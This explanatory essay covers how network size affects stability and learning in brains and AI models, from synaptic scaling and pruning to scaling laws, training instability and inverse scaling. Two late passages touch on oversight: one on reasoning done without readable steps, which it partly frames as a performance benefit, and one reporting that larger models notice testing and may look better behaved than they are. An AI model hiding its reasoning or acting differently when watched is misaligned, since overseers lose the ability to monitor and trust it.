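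Over the whole range, synaptic strength fell in proportion to the number of connections raised to the power −0.59, compared with a theoretical value of −0.5 (an inverse square root). A neuron with twice as many connections therefore had synapses about 34 per cent weaker, compared with 29 per cent in theory. Individual synapses varied a great deal, and the number of connections accounted for less than a quarter of the variation, but the average trend is close to what stability requires.

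Barral and Reyes also used light to activate some of the neurons and measured the excitation and inhibition that reached the others. The two largely cancelled in both dense and sparse cultures. Living networks can therefore correct for both the number of connections and an excess of excitation. But these neurons had developed at the density where they were tested, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a mature network would adjust to a sudden increase in connections. The new excitatory loops in epilepsy suggest that an injured adult brain sometimes adjusts too little.

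A programmer could make the correction in an artificial network at once by multiplying every connection strength by the same factor. That would probably restore stability, but it could also spoil what the network had learned, because its units would no longer receive the total inputs they were trained on. The network might need more training before it was useful again.

### Learning with unreliable synapses

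A stable network can still learn worse when it grows. The Cambridge prediction that extra connections help only up to a point comes from *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (Raman and O'Leary, 2018). The paper examines a network with N synapses that learns a task by reducing its errors, and how adding synapses that the task doesn't strictly require affects it.

The error is like the height of a landscape in which each location stands for one combination of synaptic strengths, and learning moves the network downhill. The network gets information about the slope only at intervals of length T, so in between it keeps moving in the most recent downhill direction. This works well enough if the ground is nearly flat or slopes evenly, but where the ground curves sharply, a direction that led downhill may soon lead uphill.

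In the model, each step has three ingredients.

| Ingredient | Size | What happens to its total size as synapses are added |
|---|---|---|
| Change that reduces the error | γ₁ | Stays the same |
| Errors in the learning rule, and changes due to other learning | γ₂ | Stays the same |
| Independent noise in every synapse | γ₃ per synapse | Grows with √N |

If these ingredients are unrelated to one another, the square of the network's overall speed through the landscape is

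v² = γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃²N/T.

Extra synapses help at first because useful changes add up while random errors partly cancel. Suppose that a learning rule makes useful changes and random errors of the same total size, and that all synapses influence the output equally. With one synapse, the useful change and the error both have size 1. With 100 synapses, the useful change and the error at each synapse are a tenth as large, because the total size is the square root of the sum of squares (100 × 0.1² = 1). The useful changes all push the output in the right direction, so their combined effect is 100 × 0.1, or 10. The errors push it both ways, so their combined effect is typically about 1. The larger network can therefore learn well from feedback that would be too poor for the smaller one.

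Independent noise is different because each new synapse adds its own. If the error landscape were a straight slope, random steps would leave the error unchanged on average, but the landscape's curvature makes them harmful. Near the bottom of a valley, almost every random step increases the error. Learning stops when these random steps raise the error as much as the downhill steps reduce it.

#### How the best size arises

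Two quantities describe the curvature. R is the total curvature in all directions, divided by twice the steepness of the slope. G is the curvature in the downhill direction alone, also divided by twice the steepness. To a good approximation, the network keeps learning as long as

γ₁ > T × [γ₁²G + R(γ₂²/N + γ₃²/T)].

Deriving this condition takes care because Raman and O'Leary use the same symbol for two versions of what they call local task difficulty. Their condition for when learning stops uses the difficulty for a step of standard length. Their formula for the effect of network size already includes the squared speed, v², so it has to be divided by v² before it goes into the condition, and v² then cancels out. But when they calculate the best network size, they multiply by v² again and so count it twice.

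Counting it once changes the argument. The errors in the learning rule still matter less as N grows, because they appear as γ₂²/N, but the term for synaptic noise, γ₃²/T, doesn't contain N. Twice as many synapses produce twice as much noise, but if the total curvature stays the same, each synapse matters half as much. Adding synapses would then never do harm. A best size exists only if R grows, meaning the landscape becomes more curved relative to its slope as the network expands.

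This could easily happen. Suppose that every new synapse matters as much as the old ones, with the same slope and curvature. The total curvature then grows in proportion to N. The overall steepness grows only with √N, because slopes in separate directions combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. R therefore grows with √N. If the downhill direction is no more curved than the average one, G shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the expression in square brackets becomes proportional to

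(γ₁² + γ₂²)/√N + γ₃²√N/T.

The first term falls as the network grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at

N = T(γ₁² + γ₂²)/γ₃².

When γ₂ is much larger than γ₁, this is almost the same as the best size that Raman and O'Leary calculated. So counting v² twice weakens their derivation more than their conclusion.

Their simulations also support the conclusion. They trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate a small "teacher" network with fixed random synaptic strengths. Every student could in principle have learned the task perfectly, and all started with the same error. Without synaptic noise, larger students learned faster and ended with smaller errors. With a little noise in each synapse, performance improved up to a certain size and then got worse. For the values used in one set of simulations (γ₁ = 0.04, γ₂ = 1.5, T = 1), the formula above gives a best size of about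 1,400 synapses when the synaptic noise, γ₃, is 0.04, and about 900 when it is 0.05.

The toy formula 100/N + 0.01N, whose numbers are invented, illustrates the general shape of the penalty for a network with N synapses.

| Synapses | 100/N | 0.01N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

The total penalty is lowest at 100 synapses, and doubling that number raises it by only a quarter. In the version with square roots, doubling raises it by just 6 per cent. If real networks behave similarly, a modest surplus of synapses should do little harm, and only a large one would be a serious handicap.

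#### Does the limit apply to artificial networks?

Raman and O'Leary stress that artificial networks don't have this unavoidable noise. A parameter stored in a computer keeps its value until training changes it, so γ₃ is zero and the best size is infinite. Synapses are much less stable. According to *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (2026), the spines whose size reflects synaptic strength grow or shrink substantially over hours to days. The size limit could apply to an AI that ran on analogue chips, because their physical components drift, but designers could use digital chips instead.

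Training does involve other kinds of error. For instance, a program usually estimates the slope from a small sample of examples, and the estimate is never exact. But in the model, a larger network can overcome such errors in the learning rule, so the theory is an argument for adding connections to an artificial network.

*Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary, 2019), the published version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion about noisy synapses. It suggests that this may explain why hyperconnectivity sometimes accompanies learning difficulties. Nobody has measured all three ingredients in a living circuit, so we still don't know whether any human brain is larger than its best size.

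#### Feedback can become too vague

Redundant synapses help only if the learning rule remains accurate as the network grows. Raman and O’Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, describe a simple rule that doesn't. The network changes all its synapses at random, keeps the change if performance improves, and reverses it if performance gets worse. A brain could plausibly do this with a single chemical signal for success. But in a landscape with many dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to straight downhill. On average, the fraction of each step that goes in the best direction is

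√(2/(πN)),

or about 8 per cent with 100 synapses and 0.8 per cent with 10,000. This loss counteracts the benefit of a larger network.

One solution is to give different parts of the network their own feedback. Researchers divide the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain, into 15 compartments, each with its own types of dopamine neuron that signal different kinds of reward and punishment. Artificial networks have an even better solution in backpropagation, their usual training method, which calculates a separate correction for every parameter, so the feedback remains precise however many parameters there are.

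### When sparse wiring works better

Even without noisy synapses, connecting everything to everything can be a mistake. The cerebellum contains huge numbers of small neurons called granule cells, each receiving only about four inputs from fibres that carry signals from the rest of the brain. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, simulated a small piece of this circuit, with about 480 granule cells and 180 fibre endings. They trained a simple program to sort patterns of activity into categories and measured how quickly it learned.

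The program learned up to eight times faster from the granule cells than directly from the fibres when each cell had two to five inputs, but more slowly when each had 16. Cells that share many inputs tend to respond alike, so they add little information, and if every cell received every input, they would all respond identically.

Too many connections can also make neurons fire together in bursts. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, simulated 100 neurons, 80 of them excitatory. They stimulated one group of neurons until another group fired. Synapses grew stronger or weaker depending on which neuron fired first, and over time the network learned to stop the stimulation sooner. It learned best with 20 to 30 connections per neuron. With fewer, there was sometimes no path from the first group to the second. Sinapayen and colleagues suspect that with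 more connections, bursts interfered with learning, because when all the neurons fire at once, their timing doesn't show which synapse helped.

A fully connected network learned an even harder version of the task when the researchers added a rule that briefly weakened the output of neurons firing too rapidly. Here, dense wiring was a problem only when nothing controlled the activity.

In *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks*, Fruengel and Oberlaender (2025) tested larger artificial networks on recognising handwritten digits. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their units were connected in loops, and they received each image one part at a time. The sparse networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections between units, while the dense ones had all of them.

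| Units | Training | Correct answers, sparse | Correct answers, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60,000 images, seen once | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| 20,000 | 60,000 images, best result in 50 rounds | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| 20,000 | 500 images, best result in 50 rounds | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| 500 | 500 images, best result in 50 rounds | 57.0% | 66.0% |

The large sparse networks did far better than the large dense ones when training was short or examples were scarce. With long training and many examples, the difference almost disappeared, so the extra connections mainly slowed learning and did no lasting harm. In small networks, dense wiring was better. Fruengel and Oberlaender also compared large sparse networks with smaller dense ones that had the same number of connections, and the sparse ones still did better after a short training. If the number of connections is limited, it therefore seems better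 to have more units with fewer connections each, at least in networks of this kind.

The sparse networks were also more robust. After one round of training, the researchers took networks of 10,000 units and silenced 90 per cent of the units at random. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points in the sparse networks and by 33 in the dense ones, which had relied on fewer active units.

These advantages depended on the network's design. In networks that only passed signals forward, sparse wiring made little difference to large networks and usually harmed small ones. It also stopped helping when the researchers replaced the units' response function with one that had no threshold. Most current language models pass each token forward through a series of layers, so the benefit of sparse wiring elsewhere is a weak reason to expect that they have too many connections.

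### Growing a network and then pruning it

Extra size can also help a network for a while and then hinder it. Steinberg, Advani and Sompolinsky (2020), in *A new role for circuit expansion for learning in neural networks*, trained a simple student network on examples that a teacher network had sorted into two categories, with some mistakes. The student had the same structure as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher's rule exactly, but its training method only worked if it could reproduce all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

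With 100 inputs, the student network could fit at most about 600 examples. Steinberg and colleagues then added extra units that each responded to a random combination of the inputs. The network could then fit about 3,500 examples at five times its original size and about 7,500 at ten times. Learning from more examples helped it approximate the real rule more closely.

The best results came when only about 2 per cent of the extra units were active at a time and the researchers removed all of them after training. Because each extra unit responded to few examples, it could fit a teacher's mistake without changing how the network treated everything else. This left the original connections free to learn the rule, and removing the extra units discarded much of what the network had memorised about the mistakes. When half of the extra units were active at a time, the network also relied on them to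 apply the rule, so removing them made performance slightly worse. Even with them in place, the network performed worse than the 2 per cent version did after its extra units were removed.

This may be one reason children's brains make so many synapses and then remove them. It also suggests that an AI could borrow extra hardware for training and then run the finished system on less. However, the model is very simple, with a single layer of trained connections, and part of the benefit comes from a training method that can't tolerate mistakes. Many modern methods can, so they may benefit less.

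### Simulating hallucinations and delusions

Errors in a learning task are very different from disordered thought. A few researchers have tried to reproduce something closer to psychosis in small networks that process language.

In 1997, Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan simulated a network that recognised words in unclear speech, using a working memory of the preceding words to fill in those it missed. To imitate the pruning of synapses in adolescence, they removed the weaker connections from this memory. Performance improved until they had removed about 65 per cent of the connections. Beyond that, the network recognised fewer words correctly and began to report words when there was no speech, much like a person hearing voices.

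The model fits the theory that people with schizophrenia have lost too many synapses. Moderate pruning improved the network, which suggests that a network can also have too many connections. The unpruned network was less accurate than the moderately pruned one but didn't hallucinate. False words appeared only when too few connections were left. When Hoffman and McGlashan removed whole units instead, a small loss again helped, but even a large one didn't produce hallucinations, so they depended on what was removed as well as how much.

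In 2011, Hoffman and colleagues published experiments in which delusions came from a different change to a neural network. The network, DISCERN, learned stories and then retold them. Some stories were about the ordinary life of a first-person narrator, and others were about criminals. The researchers disrupted copies of the trained network in eight ways, based on theories of schizophrenia. They then compared the errors in the copies' stories with the errors made by 37 patients and 20 healthy people who tried to retell a story they had heard earlier.

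Hyperlearning, as the researchers called it, matched the patients best. While the network was storing its memories, they exaggerated its prediction-error signal, so each error changed its connections too much. The memories then blended together. DISCERN began to put the narrator into the crime stories, and one output included a claim of responsibility for a terrorist bombing. It mixed up the characters consistently, so the stories resembled a fixed delusion more than random nonsense.

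The match with patients doesn't prove that hyperlearning causes schizophrenia, because DISCERN was trained on only a small collection of stories and the researchers could compare only the disruptions they had thought of. But the experiment does show that a network can develop something like a delusion without gaining or losing any connections.

More hardware could still cause hyperlearning by accident. Suppose an owner doubles the number of connections into each unit and lets every connection change by as much as before. If the changes all push the unit's output in the same direction, each correction moves it twice as far. A correction that used to be the right size could then overshoot, and new lessons could overwrite old ones. The owner would have to make each change smaller, much as May's system needs weaker links when it gains parts.

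## Do artificial neural networks improve or break down when built larger?

Larger artificial networks usually do better than smaller ones if they also get more training data. Some have broken down during training, but developers have found fixes for most of these breakdowns. Some have also done worse than smaller networks on particular tasks, though later models recovered on many of them. In nearly all of this research, developers trained each network at its full size from the start, so the results don't show what happens when someone enlarges an AI that already works.

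### Overfitting and double descent

For decades, the main worry about large networks was overfitting, which means learning chance details of the training examples along with the general pattern. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, each with a small error. A line has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, and will slightly miss most of the points. A curve with ten parameters can pass through all of them, but it may have to swing up and down to do so, which makes it bad at predicting new measurements. Statisticians therefore advised keeping the number of parameters well below the number of examples.

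Neural networks often worked well despite breaking this rule. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks memorised the labels, so they had enough capacity to overfit. Yet when trained on the correct labels, networks of the same design recognised new pictures well.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as statisticians expected. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit every training example. Beyond that, it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the model has essentially one way to fit all the examples, including any mistakes in them, and that fit tends to be contorted. A much larger model can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find one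 of the smoother ones.

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern neural networks. Enlarging a network can raise its error on new data to a peak, but enlarging it further may bring the error back down. Near the peak, even training on more examples could make a network worse. The peak was clearest when some of the labels were wrong, and stopping the training early often removed it. Anyone who tested sizes only up to the peak would have wrongly concluded that large networks fail.

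### What the scaling laws predict

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e² (about 7.4) equally likely tokens. That number is the model's perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

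In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law, a fitted formula for how the loss falls as a model grows. With plenty of text to learn from, each doubling of model size reduced the loss by about 5 per cent. They advised developers with ten times as much training compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), this work led developers to train ever larger models.

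Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were too large for the amount of text they learned from. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

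The constants depend on the training text. For a large collection of web pages, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives values that work out at E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. With these constants, the formula predicts the following losses for a 70-billion-parameter model and some larger ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

| Model size | Training text | Training compute | Loss |
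|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1× | 2.025 |
| Doubled | Same | 2× | 2.008 |
| Doubled | Doubled | 4× | 1.991 |
| Quadrupled | Same | 4× | 1.994 |
| Eight times larger | Eight times more | 64× | 1.944 |
| Infinite | Same | Infinite | 1.947 |

Doubling the model's size reduces the size penalty by about 22 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.061, but doesn't change the other two terms, so the loss falls by only 0.017. Doubling the text as well lowers it by the same amount again. If the text stays the same, extra size does no harm in this formula, but each further doubling helps less than the last. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would do slightly worse than one eight times the original size trained on eight times as much text.

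Even a fall of 0.017 in the loss can matter, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and many of them are easy for any decent model to predict. A small change in the average can come from a large improvement on the few tokens that depend on, for example, the result of a calculation.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with about the same training compute, a quarter of the parameters, and more than four times as much training text. The formula with the constants above also predicts this result, giving a loss of 2.050 for Gopher, whose data penalty was nearly three times its size penalty. Gopher's extra parameters weren't harmful in themselves, but the compute they used would have helped more if DeepMind had used it to train on more text.

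Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the ratio for Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 at only 1 to 2 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes with the amount of compute because α and β are nearly equal. But this ratio is best only for training, and many developers train smaller models on far more text because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

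Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and found that the formula's published constants didn't agree with the original paper's other estimates, although their corrected constants did. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models keep improving during extremely long training, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The formula also couldn't reveal a harmful effect of size, because A/N^α can only fall as N grows. The better evidence that size helps is that the formula fitted hundreds of models well and then worked for Chinchilla, which was more than four times larger than any of them.

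In the original experiments, each model was trained on each piece of text once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore distinguishes the amount of unique text from the total amount a model is trained on, including repeats. The distinction matters because developers may run out of good new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but further repetition helped less and less.

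### Returns to size in 2025 and 2026

Most developers now train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the stage the scaling laws describe, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

By the end of 2024, larger pretraining runs seemed to be producing smaller gains. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large runs. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was reportedly a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. The article also gave a more favourable explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic had successfully trained a large model, Claude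 3.5 Opus, but had used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it.

OpenAI released Orion in 2025 as GPT-4.5. In December 2026, Kaplan, who had since co-founded Anthropic, published figures that help show what GPT-4.5's greater size achieved. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists them with scores on an index Anthropic uses to summarise a model's general ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
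|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Kaplan argued that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, as it did for o1 and o3. But neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the training in long reasoning that OpenAI gave to o1 and o3, so comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is a fairer test of size. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. Its extra size did help, but it was disappointing because a cheaper method gave a larger improvement.

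Pretraining then began to improve again. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says that the loss on the company's main test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than web pages, so these numbers can't be compared with those from the scaling law. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Pachocki says that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

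Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely choices, fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the unknown minimum loss, E in the formula. This is plausible because what remains to be learned is presumably the hardest part. But TheZvi points out that many things improved at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results.

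Larger models also don't account for all of the drop in loss. Pachocki attributes its steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and better methods can reduce the loss at any model size. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations each. That limit is about 170 times the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher, but these models show that a developer can make large gains without an extraordinarily large run.

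Google DeepMind's account of its model Gemini 4 Argon is similarly ambiguous. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on a general index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of a similar class. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. More compute evidently still helps, but Google could have used it for a larger model, more text or more reinforcement learning.

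Tests of unwritten reasoning, in which a model has to answer without first writing out any steps, give more direct evidence of what pretraining adds. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models got better at this as their pretraining loss fell. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers other evidence of the same relationship. Better pretraining apparently lets a model work through more of a problem without writing anything down. Both works treat this as a safety problem, since people can't read unwritten reasoning, but it is clearly a benefit for the model's own performance.

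### How large training runs go wrong

Training becomes unstable if it moves the parameters too far in each step. Suppose the error is x², which is smallest at x = 0 and has slope 2x. A program that subtracts 0.4 times the slope turns x into 0.2x, so x quickly approaches zero. If it subtracts 1.1 times the slope, x becomes −1.2x. Each step then overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side, so the error grows until the program stops or fails.

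In a large model, the loss surface may curve gently in most directions and sharply in a few, and the curvature changes during training. A learning rate that worked for a smaller model, or for the first month of training, may later be too high.

One sign of trouble in training is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. Google's engineers saw about 20 of them in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, but none while training its smaller versions. After each spike, they restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. The same text caused no spike when they used it at a different point in training. The spikes therefore came from the combination of particular text and the model's state at the time, and the engineers got past them without making the model smaller.

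Attention, the part of a language model that scores earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one, can also fail if training pushes those scores too far apart. The scores are converted into shares that add up to 100 per cent. If two tokens score 3 and 2, they receive shares of 73 and 27 per cent. If training multiplies the scores by ten, to 30 and 20, the shares become 99.995 and 0.005 per cent, and the model effectively uses only one token. Worse, a small change to the scores then hardly changes the shares, so the signal used to correct the scores during training is about 4,000 times weaker.

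When Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained image-recognition models with about 8 billion parameters, the attention scores became enormous and the loss rose out of control after a few thousand steps. They fixed this by rescaling the two sets of numbers that attention multiplies to produce each score. With that change, they trained a model with 22 billion parameters.

In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that very small models fail in the same way when their learning steps are too large, and that the same fix works. Developers can therefore look for many of these problems in small models before starting a large run. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a method that shrinks the parameters that produce attention scores whenever those scores exceed a limit. It used the method to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without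 a loss spike.

Other common precautions are starting training with very small steps and limiting the size of any single correction. These measures take skill and waste some compute. They also depend on someone noticing the problem and having a saved copy of the network to return to, which a growing brain does not have.

### Extra pathways between layers

Research at the Chinese company DeepSeek provides the closest parallel in large AI models to the idea that too many connections destabilise a mind. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave language models extra pathways between their layers, which improved the models' performance but made them unstable. The researchers then restored stability while keeping the pathways.

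In an ordinary language model, each layer adds its result to the numbers it received:

output = input + what the layer computes from the input

A residual connection passes a layer's input through unchanged, so information from the first layers can reach the last, and a layer that can't improve the result can add almost nothing to it.

Hyper-connections, which researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance introduced in 2024, replace this single pathway with several parallel ones. DeepSeek used four. The model blends the four into one input for each layer, then distributes the layer's output among them. It also mixes the pathways with one another, using a four-by-four grid of strengths that it learns during training. The layers require no extra computation. In DeepSeek's tests, hyper-connections reduced the loss by 0.027, and mixing the pathways accounted for 0.022 of that.

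The mixing also makes the model unstable. Suppose a simpler model has two pathways, each carrying a signal of 1, and at each layer a pathway keeps 0.9 of its own signal and receives 0.3 of the other's. Both signals are 1.2 after one layer and about 3,000 after 44 layers.

Xie and colleagues measured almost exactly this much amplification in a model with 27 billion parameters. The greatest possible gain across many layers approached 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary residual connection. This is a worst-case measure, so a typical signal may have grown much less, but the amplification still disrupted training. After about 12,000 steps, the loss suddenly rose and the corrections to the parameters became erratic.

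To fix the instability, the researchers required every strength in the grid to be zero or positive, and every row and column to add up to 1. They called the result manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. Suppose two pathways carry signals of 4 and 2, and each keeps 0.75 of its own signal and receives 0.25 of the other's. The new signals are 3.5 and 2.5. The pathways have exchanged information, but the total is still 6. Applying several such grids in a row has the same effect as applying one grid of the same kind, so the total stays constant through any number of layers.

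The model still learns the strengths freely. A program then makes them all positive and rescales each grid's rows and columns in turn, 20 times. This meets the required totals only approximately, and the largest gain in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6. Training was as stable as with ordinary residual connections and took 6.7 per cent longer.

The final models' scores on five of the eight tests were as follows.

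| Test | Ordinary model | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

At this size, the model with unconstrained hyper-connections beat the ordinary one on all eight tests, even though its training had been unstable. Adding the constraint improved the scores further on seven of the tests. The constraint may matter more in larger models, where instability could ruin the training.

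Xie and colleagues also trained models of 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, and found that the advantage of mHC over the ordinary design shrank only slightly as the models grew. DeepSeek later used the method for the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so it was evidently useful outside a small experiment. However, *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint rules out some useful ways of mixing the pathways, and that the small errors left by the rescaling can build up in very deep networks.

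DeepSeek fixed the problem by limiting the combined strength of the connections, as May's criterion would suggest, without having to remove any. Neurons in crowded cultures make a similar correction.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A larger model can train smoothly, predict text better than a smaller one and still do worse at a task people want it to do. In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models performed worse. They awarded prizes to 11 tasks and identified four main causes of the worse performance.

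Larger models sometimes relied on memory when they should have followed an instruction. When asked to finish "a stitch in time saves" with the word "money", a model that knows the proverb well is more likely to write "nine". Larger models were also better at imitating bad reasoning in their training text. In other tasks, the examples in the question suggested a misleading rule. In one, models had to judge whether a person had been right to take a bet, given the odds. The good bets in the examples had always won and the bad ones had always lost, so a model could learn to judge each bet by its result.

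The remaining cause of larger models scoring worse was an easier task hidden inside the real one. In a multiple-choice question that contains the word "not", for example, the easier task is to answer the same question without the "not". A small model can't do either task, so its answers are no better than chance. A larger model has learned the facts but doesn't account for the "not", so it chooses the wrong answer with high confidence and scores worse than the small model.

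If that explanation is right, even larger models should learn the other half and recover, and on many tasks they did. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. On six, performance fell as models grew and then rose again at the largest sizes, while only four still showed a steady decline. Showing the models one worked example, or letting them write out their reasoning, reduced the problem further. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on the questions about bets as they grew, but in 2023 the company reported that GPT-4 answered all of them correctly.

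These results make a permanent decline with size look unusual, but they can't show how common temporary declines are, because the contestants were looking for failures and developers rarely publish the same model at enough sizes for anyone to find every dip.

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues raised a different concern, that larger models were becoming less reliable. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganising information. The larger models, which had usually also been trained more to follow instructions, gave more correct answers, but they were much less likely to avoid a question they couldn't answer. They still made mistakes on some easy questions, so people couldn't assume that a model was safe to use for simple work.

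A larger model can give both more right answers and more wrong ones than a smaller model. Suppose a small model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 30. A larger one that answers every question might get 65 right and 35 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The increase in wrong answers probably has more to do with how the developers trained the model to respond than with its size, because training that rewards answers and gives no credit for admitting ignorance encourages guessing.

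Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study with the models of late 2026, but there are signs that developers can reverse the trend. According to Artificial Analysis, a fall in hallucinations (confident false statements) was one of the main reasons for Gemini 4 Argon's higher score.

Larger models also show little sign of behaving more erratically in general. Kaplan's December figures include an automated score for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, on which lower is better. The score fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan warned that the larger models are better at noticing when someone is testing them, which could make them look better behaved than they are.

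### Do deeper models use their extra layers?

Developers can enlarge a model by making its layers wider or adding more layers. More layers should in principle let the model reason through more steps before it produces each token. For example, if the model is asked "Who was king when the author of *Hamlet* died?", one layer could identify Shakespeare, a later layer could recall the year he died, and an even later layer could find the king.

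*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás et al., 2025) examines how models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families use their layers. Layers in the second half of a model contributed much less, relative to the signal already passing through them, than layers in the first half. Skipping one of these later layers also had much less effect on the layers after it and on the final answer. The study found no evidence that the models used more layers to combine intermediate results when questions needed more steps.

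Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model does anything a shallower one doesn't. They fitted simple formulas to convert the signals inside a shallow model into those inside a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If the deeper model had done what the shallow one did and then done something new, the whole shallow model should have matched only the deeper model's earlier layers. They concluded that deeper models spread the same sort of computation over more layers, in finer steps.

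*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended this research to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers for substantial work, but about the same proportion of their layers. Neither training models to write long chains of reasoning nor giving them harder problems increased this proportion.

These layers still contribute something. Deeper models perform better, and fine adjustments could account for some of the improvement. The signals inside a model are also hard to interpret, and a method designed to detect large changes may miss small but important ones. But the results suggest that the models in these studies underused much of their depth, and that adding layers is an inefficient way to give a model longer chains of thought.

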